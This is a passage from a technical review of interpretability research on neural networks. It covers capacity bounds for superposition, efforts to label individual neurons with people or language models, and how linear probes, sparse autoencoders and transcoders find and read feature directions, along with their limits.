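Because the constants are unspecified, the table is a more reliable guide to how the requirements grow than to how large they are. Going from 10 to 100 active features multiplies the width for nonlinear recovery by about 9. For linear readout of every combination, it multiplies the necessary width by about 43 and the sufficient width by 100. A layer of 14,336 neurons might or might not be wide enough to read every combination of 10 active features linearly. It probably isn't wide enough for 100, though it could be if the constant is small enough.

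If only typical combinations matter, 4,096 dimensions are enough for ten active features. The interference has a typical size of √(10/4,096), or about 0.05, and even the largest among 100 million readings should be about 0.28. With a hundred active features, the typical size rises to about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 would wrongly report about 69,000 inactive features as on, along with the hundred active ones. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but misses more of the active features.

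Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same contrast for on-off features read with a ReLU. Typical combinations can have up to about d/log m active features, but the limit is about √d if every combination must be read correctly. One of their examples stores 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap exactly 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are on, an inactive feature reads at most 3/7 and an active one at least 5/7, so a threshold separates them. If four are on, an inactive feature and an active one can both read 4/7, so a threshold may not separate them. Even so, they show a combination of six active features that a single threshold identifies correctly.

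Their guarantees for random directions are much less precise. With 100 million features in 4,096 dimensions, every combination of active features is readable up to a limit that, by the formulas, lies somewhere between 2 and 215 features active at once.

It is unclear which of these standards a language model has to meet. The calculation for typical combinations assumes that which features are active together is unrelated to how their directions overlap. But training can arrange the directions of correlated features, such as "December" and "Christmas", so that the interference helps or does little harm. The model also might not be restricted to linear readout. A single layer reads features through weighted sums, but Vompa notes that several transformer layers together can perform the repeated corrections of a nonlinear decoder. A model could then store features too densely for any linear probe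 to read them all.

### Computing new features takes more room than storing them

So far the layer has only had to preserve the features it received. An MLP block also has to compute new ones, which takes many more neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute pairwise ANDs. Each AND is a new feature that is on when two given input features, such as "in French" and "about cooking", are both on.

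Their lower bound comes from counting possible tasks. Suppose a network has to compute M different ANDs and deliver them in a specified order, and that one architecture must be able to do this for any order, given suitable weights. There are M! orders, and two different orders can't use the same weights, because the same weights always give the same outputs. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂(M!) bits, which is roughly M log₂ M. If a network has a fixed number of layers with n neurons each and stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, its weights contain on the order of n² bits. So M can be at most of order

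n²/log n.

The limit on computing with features doesn't apply to storing them, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into n dimensions grows exponentially with n. For computation, Adler and Shavit showed that a similar limit holds even if the network may make some errors, and they constructed networks that come close to it. When only a few input features are on at once, about √M × log M neurons are enough to compute M ANDs without error, and the outputs can feed into further layers of the same kind.

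The same count gives an upper limit for one MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B. The block has three sets of 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 176 million weights, which take up 2.8 billion bits at 16 bits each. Those bits can specify the order of at most about 111 million ANDs. By comparison, about 2 × 10^62 directions with overlaps below 0.2 fit into the space of the block's neurons.

The ceiling applies to a block that could learn any such list, but a particular list can need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and others that makes every pairwise AND of the input features readable, using fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound would require for an arbitrary list of that length. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a block that always computes every pair doesn't need to specify which pairs to compute.

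In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give exact constants for reading ANDs out of a layer. They consider m on-off features with random directions, of which a random k are on. To test for an AND, a neuron in the next layer adds the projections onto the two features' directions. The sum is about 2 if both are on, 1 if one is on and 0 if neither is, so the obvious threshold is 1.5. When m is vastly larger than k, all the ANDs are likely to be correct once the width exceeds about 8k ln m.

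Choosing the best threshold reduces this to about 2k ln m. The best threshold is above 1.5 because inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the most extreme interference tends to come from them and cause false alarms. In simulations with 1,024 active features out of about 10^12, the better threshold got every AND right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while 1.5 did so in only two.

When ten of 100 million features are on, the formulas of Li and colleagues suggest a width of about 675 for reading each feature and about 1,564 for reading their pairwise ANDs. With a hundred on, the widths are about 8,300 and 23,000. The formulas are exact only in the limit of many active features. If someone can choose the active features after seeing the directions, the required width again grows with k² log m.

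These widths are for the layer being read. Each AND needs its own neuron in the next layer, and 100 million features have about 5 × 10^15 pairs, so no real layer could compute them all this way. More outputs than inputs would also be active at once. Ten active features have 45 active pairs and a hundred have 4,950, and a later layer would have to store them all.

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A 2025 experiment seemed to show a network with 50 neurons learning to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. As Shi and colleagues recount, a later analysis traced its apparent advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the training target. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a version of the task without this flaw, in which a network trained to minimize squared error handled half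 of the features and dropped the rest.

When training minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network handled all 100 features approximately. Each feature used its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons. Each neuron served 10 to 12 features, so the active feature could be identified from its combination of neurons but not from any single neuron.

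### How many features does a trained model have?

None of these results gives the number of features a particular model represents. The formulas take the total number of features and the number active at once, and give the width that would be enough or necessary. Working backwards from a layer's width doesn't give the number of features it represents, because a layer with room for 10^17 directions may represent only a few thousand. The answer would also depend on what counts as a feature, which is disputed.

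Adler and Shavit say the number of features in real models is poorly understood. They cite researchers who found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude larger. The twelve million figure came from an experiment with learned directions, not from a bound.

Being able to read a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. According to Shi and colleagues, a weighted sum can read any pairwise AND of the inputs even in suitable random networks that have never been trained. Counting all readable features would therefore include some that didn't come from training.

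Borobia and colleagues showed that random directions come within 0.05 percent of the smallest possible interference when one uses the best linear readout, so finding a model's directions close to that minimum isn't evidence of heavy packing. They then examined 40 released sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the output weights of MLP blocks. All 40 had more interference than random directions, between 0.55 and 20 percent above the minimum. As more features are active at once, there comes a point where at least one feature can't be guaranteed to be detected correctly by any weighted sum and threshold. Each of the 40 sets reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random set.

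Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of a model had interference only 0.4 to 0.7 percent above the minimum, so the extra interference in the trained model seems to reflect something it learned. This doesn't show how many features the layer stores, because researchers choose the number of directions in a sparse autoencoder before they train it.

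## What has been found by labelling neurons one at a time?

Researchers can try labelling a layer's neurons and then check how well the labels predict what the neurons do, however many features the layer represents. Sharkey and colleagues trace this approach to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. The attempts from before 2025 are dated, because they used small networks or had older AI models write the labels, but they include some of the most careful tests. The newest methods mostly try to fix the faults those tests exposed.

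### Opposite results on image classifiers

The quickest way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether this works better for single neurons than for random directions in a layer's activation space. They used AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, and networks that recognize handwritten digits. They picked the images with the highest values for each neuron or direction and inspected them by eye. The images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron. In a digit network, for example, one neuron responded to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

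Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found the opposite. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, and most of the labels marked the exact pixels. In a convolutional layer, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its activations form a map. Bau and colleagues marked the positions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared this region with the region of each concept:

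score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. The threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8 percent of their area. It is still well above chance, because two random regions that each cover 0.5 percent of the pixels would score about 0.0025.

They then randomly rotated the axes of a layer with 256 neurons, in an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network could work as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), single neurons also matched most concepts better than the best rotated direction did.

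Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the top few images resemble one another. Similar images have similar activation vectors, so the most extreme images along almost any direction will probably include some that look alike. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on other inputs. Bau and colleagues checked, across a whole dataset, whether a direction matches a concept people have a name for. Few random directions pass this test, and neurons pass it much more often.

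The choice of layer may also matter, since Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer, while Szegedy and colleagues mainly studied the last layer of features before the output. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that neurons in the fully connected layers near the output tend to respond to a mixture of concepts. The image that most activated one of these neurons was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

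The rotation test compares neurons with random directions only. It leaves open whether carefully chosen directions would do better than either.

### InceptionV1, neuron by neuron

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Based on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in the space of neuron activations, is understandable. They did not measure what share of neurons this is true of.

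Their best-supported labels are for curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each one responds to a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues supported this label in seven ways:

1. They generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves.
2. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle.
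3. It responded to artificial drawings of curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually switched off and the neuron for the next angle switched on.
5. The weights leading into the neuron form a method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use it detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. When they set all the weights by hand to detect curves, the result behaved much like the original.

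Even so, they could not exclude rare or weak responses to something else.

Other neurons clearly have several meanings. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron wasn't detecting a property cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues considered such neurons a major obstacle to understanding circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

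### GPT-4 labels every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Thousands of hours of expert work are hard to repeat for every new model, so researchers handed the task to language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes, describe the three steps:

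1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most, along with the activation at each token. It writes a short label.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the label and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

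In its summary of the project, OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of labels score poorly, although more than 1,000 neurons have labels that score at least 0.8. Scores fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. The scores were low partly because of GPT-4's labelling. Its labels were worse than those written by people, more capable models wrote better labels, and scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels.

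But the neurons themselves were probably part of the reason for the low scores. Bills and colleagues took random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted them to make them easier to explain. These directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to raise that same score, but it does show that GPT-4 could explain some directions in that layer.

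### What a high score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the highest-scoring labels. About 1,700 labels, or 0.6 percent of all neurons, had a score of at least 0.8, and they picked 300 of these at random. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the label and searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron.

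On average, only 64 percent of the words that fit a label activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of the words that activated it fit the label. In one sentence, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, labels with higher scores were no more accurate. Huang and colleagues treated any value above zero as activation, so weak responses counted as much as strong ones.

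The scoring method had made such errors hard to see. It used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5 percent, so the label can get a perfect score despite being wrong about half the years it names.

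EleutherAI, an open research group, illustrates the same bias with a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still score well because it covers every case in which the unit is active. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

### Starting from the feature instead

Researchers can also start with a feature and look for its neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 features, such as the language of a text, the programming language of a file or a person's occupation. They studied seven models from EleutherAI's open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they fitted linear probes that could use at most *k* neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to read the feature.

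In the early layers, many neurons each responded to a large collection of unrelated phrases, and identifying one phrase, such as "social security", took several neurons together. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. In larger models, features needed fewer neurons on average. Some features gained their own neuron, some split into more specific features, and many did not change in any clear way.

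This could be consistent with the fall in GPT-4's scores, because Gurnee and colleagues tested features that people had chosen, while Bills and colleagues tried to label every neuron. A larger model could have more neurons dedicated to nameable properties and also many more that are hard to describe briefly.

The choice of examples can also make a probe's results misleading. If the examples are politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call their neurons "seemingly" dedicated, and say that no method can yet determine whether a neuron has only one meaning.

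Another approach is to check whether the same neurons appear in separately trained models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares five GPT-2 models that started from different random weights, on the hypothesis that recurring neurons are more likely to have a single meaning. A later paper on neuron weights, discussed below, describes the recurring neurons as a small set.

### The price of labelling a whole model

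In October 2024, the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives each neuron two labels, one for its strongest positive activations and one for its strongest negative ones. One neuron, for example, has strongly negative activations for places around Seattle and Portland and strongly positive ones for phrases such as "east coast".

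Choi and colleagues' main improvement was to generate many candidate labels for each neuron and keep the best. For one neuron that responds to fragments like "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The final labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model they had trained on earlier top-scoring labels.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise labels after seeing their scores. The 0.61 average is far above the 0.151 in the GPT-2 XL study, partly because Choi and colleagues scored labels using a model they had trained to predict activations from labels. When they used a general-purpose model instead, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. Scores varied by layer, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising.

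The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The expert took 3.6 minutes to write one label. At that speed, one person would need nearly 14 years of full-time work to label every neuron once, and twice as long to cover both signs.

The table applies the same price to other models and to combinations of neurons.

| What to label | Number | Cost at 4.6 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | $21,000 |
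| Neurons in Llama 3 405B | 6,709,248 | $309,000 |
| Neurons in Kimi K3 | about 254 million | $11.7 million |
| Pairs of neurons in the same layer, Llama 3.1 8B | about 3.3 billion | $151 million |
| On-off patterns of one layer, Llama 3.1 8B | about 10^4315 | about $10^4314 |

The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so the cost of labelling doesn't depend on the number of possible patterns. The figures for the two larger models are probably too low, since running a larger model on the same texts costs more. In Kimi K3, each expert also processes only about 2 percent of the tokens, so collecting equally good examples would take much more text. But even if labelling cost several times more, the cost would be small compared with that of training such a model.

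The labels may not apply when a neuron is less strongly active. Choi and colleagues wrote them from each neuron's strongest activations and scored them on 20 texts with strong activations and five random ones. They found that some of the model's behaviours depended on neurons at lower activations. For example, some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on texts that had nothing to do with it. Shared neurons in the toy models of superposition were likewise easiest to interpret at their strongest activations.

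### Several labels for each neuron

Two methods from 2026 are designed to capture the meanings that a single label misses. One, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), has a language model draft a broad description of a neuron and split it into separate conditions. It then groups similar conditions and revises each group's label up to five times, using the neuron's activations as feedback. The revisions raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10.

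| Model | Average number of meanings per neuron | Average score of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers in each model. The counts depend on how finely the language model splits its description and which conditions the method groups together, so they don't measure how many features share a neuron. They also come only from strong activations. If five labels per neuron were enough, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 2.3 million labels, which is still manageable. However, Liu and colleagues warn that the repeated revisions take more computation than writing one label.

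*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) looks for a neuron's meanings in its weights. Multiplying those weights by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron has one clear meaning, a few related tokens should stand out. If it has several, the method searches for a similar list of weights that makes a few tokens stand out more, then hides those tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call each list found this way a vocabulary channel. The method still studies one neuron at a time, and the channels are parts of that neuron's weights.

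An AI model then wrote a label for each channel. To test the labels, Avrahamy and colleagues took texts that strongly activated a neuron and gave an AI judge five labels, one from the neuron's best-matching channel and four from other neurons. The judge picked the right one 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The texts came from the top 1,000 in a sample of 2 million tokens, so this test too covered only strong activations.

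They also merged the channel labels into longer descriptions and compared these with Transluce's labels on 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The judge preferred the new descriptions most often, in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons, for texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. These texts fall just below the strongest activations that Transluce had used. This suggests that some of the poor results for neurons came from how researchers wrote the labels. It doesn't show that the new descriptions are accurate, since the judge only chose the better of two.

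### What neurons do, and what happens without them

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a neuron is active may not explain what the neuron does for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences. *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing circuits automatically, therefore asks a language model for two descriptions, one of the text that activates a neuron and one of the continuations that the neuron promotes.

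*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has one meaning, including a short description and a single causal role. A unit can meet one of these two and fail the other. The paper argues that the single causal role is essential and that a short description is just convenient for people.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL play the causal roles described by their labels, and found no evidence that they do. For a neuron with a label about years, for example, they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the value it has for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the model's answer should change to match. The test is demanding because it requires a single neuron to change the answer. A model that spreads a year over ten neurons would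 fail it even if all ten labels were right.

Another way to test a neuron is ablation, which means fixing its activation at a constant value, usually zero, and measuring how much worse the network gets. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in image classifiers. They wanted to know whether neurons that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

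(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1.

A neuron's selectivity predicted its importance poorly. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Networks that had memorized random labels were also more sensitive to losing neurons than networks that had learned real patterns.

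People have cited such results as arguments against studying single neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), for example, suggests that examining the class selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring". But a neuron can have a clear meaning without being selective for a class. A curve detector is active for many classes, so it scores low on class selectivity even though its label is among the best supported. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't examine selectivity for features other than classes.

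Ablating a single neuron can also understate its role if other neurons do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that experiments that ablated many neurons together had suggested that selectivity helps. They avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity. Their networks did not need selective neurons and sometimes worked better with fewer of them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons do matter during the first rounds of training, so ablating them in a finished network misses part of their role.

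Some single neurons in language models have clear effects. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hong and others that found neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that strongly promote words related to one concept. Removing such a neuron made the model worse at producing facts about that concept. These neurons are unusual, however. Avrahamy and colleagues measured how strongly a few tokens stand out in a neuron's output weights. On this measure, the median neuron from the 2025 study ranked above 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and above 95 percent in OLMo 7B.

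## How are meaningful directions found, and how well can they be read?

Researchers can go through a layer's neurons one by one, but it has infinitely many directions, most of which mean nothing in particular, so they have to search for the useful ones. They either fit a direction to labelled examples of a feature they already have in mind, or train a second network to produce candidate directions without labels.

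### Linear probes

A probe for "this text is in French" starts with a collection of texts, some in French and some not. The researcher runs the model on each text and saves an activation vector, often the one at the last token. The probe then computes a score from the activations a₁ to aₙ:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

In logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, a fixed function turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The trained weights are the direction, which the researcher checks on texts not used in training.

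A simpler method is to average the activation vectors of the French texts and subtract the average over all texts. In a study described by Shi and colleagues, Makelov and others used this method to find directions in GPT-2 small for a task where the model must identify who receives something in a sentence. Changing the activations along two of these directions had much the same effect on the answer as substituting activations from a different prompt, so the two directions influenced the model's behaviour.

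Probes can only find features that somebody has thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can propose directions for features nobody has named. It relies on the assumption that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation vectors.
2. Encode each vector x. The SAE has m units, called latents, and m is usually much larger than the length of x. Latent i has its own weights uᵢ and constant bᵢ, and its value is fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ). The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
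3. Decode. Each latent also has a direction dᵢ of length 1. The SAE multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results and a constant vector c. This gives a copy of the original vector, x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ.
4. Compute the loss, |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ), and adjust all the weights to reduce it. The first term penalizes inaccurate copies. The second favours explanations that use few latents with small values, and λ sets the balance between the two.
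5. Label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it, as with neurons. A language model usually does this.

The second term is necessary because, with more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum.

### Two directions from one activation vector

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative, and an SAE has learned three directions for it. All the constants are zero.

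| Latent | Encoder weights | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| Happy | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| French | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

For a text about a happy cat, the model sets "cat" to 2 and "happy" to 1. The activation vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The SAE receives only these two numbers and computes:

cat: 1 × 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2

happy: 0 × 2.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

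French: −0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −2.56, which ReLU turns into 0

The decoder then adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to recover (2.6, 0.8). The encoder weights are the separate reading directions for "cat" and "happy" from the earlier example. Projecting onto the overlapping directions themselves would have given 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1.

Using the two neurons as directions would also give a perfect copy, so accuracy alone is no reason to choose the three directions. But the neurons' values add up to 3.4, compared with 3 for the latents. For a text where only "happy" is on, with a value of 1, the total is 1.4 for the neurons and 1 for the latents. The sparsity penalty therefore pushes training towards the features' own directions.

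This encoder can't handle every combination. If "cat" and "French" are both 1, it outputs 0.65 and 0.2. This error is acceptable only if the two rarely occur together. Compressed sensing decoders can do better, but in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose an SAE partly because it is weaker, since a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot.

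The penalty also makes the values too small. If one feature is on with value v and the SAE reads it as f, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f is v − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a value of 1 is read as 0.9. Newer SAEs avoid this by controlling sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each token. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number, so some tokens can use more than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

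### The first results

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They started from Olah's argument that the space of activation vectors is so large that it has to be divided into parts. They did not use neurons as the parts because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated kinds of input. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

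They had first tried to train models with readable neurons by allowing very few neurons to be on at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a simple example shows why. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each is followed by a different token, and the model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

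So they trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors instead, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and mainly studied one with 4,096. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent. The share was 98 percent at high activations and 25 percent at the lowest. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one whose activations correlated most with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

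To compare latents with neurons more generally, one of the authors scored how interpretable each was, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small, with 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons.

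Latents also did better than neurons in automated tests. Anthropic's Claude wrote labels for both and used them to predict activations on new text, which worked much better for latents. When it used the labels to judge whether a unit made particular next tokens more likely, it was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These comparisons left out 460 latents that were never or almost never active.

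Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. One latent responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its highest normal value, the model identified itself as the bridge in its responses.

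They also compared latents with neurons in the earlier layers. In a random sample, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. Labels predicted the activations of 100 random latents better than those of 100 random neurons. In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether such comparisons are fair to neurons.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but doesn't show how an MLP block computes them. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but is trained to produce the block's output from the block's input. It resembles a classic MLP block with far more neurons, only a few of which are active for any token.

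If every MLP block has a transcoder, researchers can measure how one latent affects another in a later layer. The direct contribution is the first latent's value times the projection of its direction onto the second latent's encoder weights. If the value is 2 and the projection is 0.3, the first latent adds 0.6 to the second latent's sum. The projection depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With SAEs, the effect passes through the original block's nonlinearity, so both factors depend on the input.

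These contributions describe the transcoder, so they apply to the original model only as far as the transcoder imitates it accurately. They also treat attention patterns as fixed. Results differ on whether transcoders or SAEs better balance sparsity and accuracy. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models in the study that introduced them for this purpose, but Google DeepMind found them worse on Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues note that differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

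A later version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets each latent contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. In an 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, ran entirely through latents, compared with 37 percent for ordinary transcoders of the same total size. The rest ran through errors that the latents did not account for.

### What the directions leave out

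*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs. It separates four questions: whether an SAE recovers the true features, whether people can describe its latents, whether the model computes with them, and whether they are useful for a task. Success on one does not imply success on the others. Studies of usefulness can also reach different conclusions because they set different tasks, give the methods different information, or compare SAEs with different alternatives.

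One problem concerns the part of the activations that an SAE fails to copy. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Larger SAEs leave less, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a formula that Engels and others fitted to the unexplained share for an SAE with m latents:

0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

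| Latents | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| No limit | 19% |

The last figure extrapolates far beyond the SAEs that anyone measured, so it isn't a proven floor.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of how much a direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, even though replacing the activations along that direction barely changed the output. An SAE trained to preserve the output, with an added loss term for activations in later layers, used only two latents for that direction.

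To change latent i from fᵢ to a new value gᵢ, researchers can add (gᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ to the original activation vector. This keeps the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing the vector with the SAE's copy would remove that part, which could distort the experiment.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents also affects what they mean. A concept with one latent in a small SAE can have several in a larger one, which is known as feature splitting. The smallest SAE of Bricken and colleagues had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Another of their SAEs had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

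Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model has clusters of similar features, and that a smaller SAE summarizes each cluster while a larger one shows the details. If so, the number of latents matters less. But an SAE can split features even when there are no finer details. Makelov and others generated data with exactly two features and found that a random set of 1,000 directions had a lower loss than the best set of two.

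Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "is the word *short*". Both are on for the word "short", each with a value of 1, so an SAE with a latent for each has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could instead learn a single direction for "short" that includes "starts with S", and switch off the "starts with S" latent for that word. The combined direction has length 1, so its latent needs a value of √2. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

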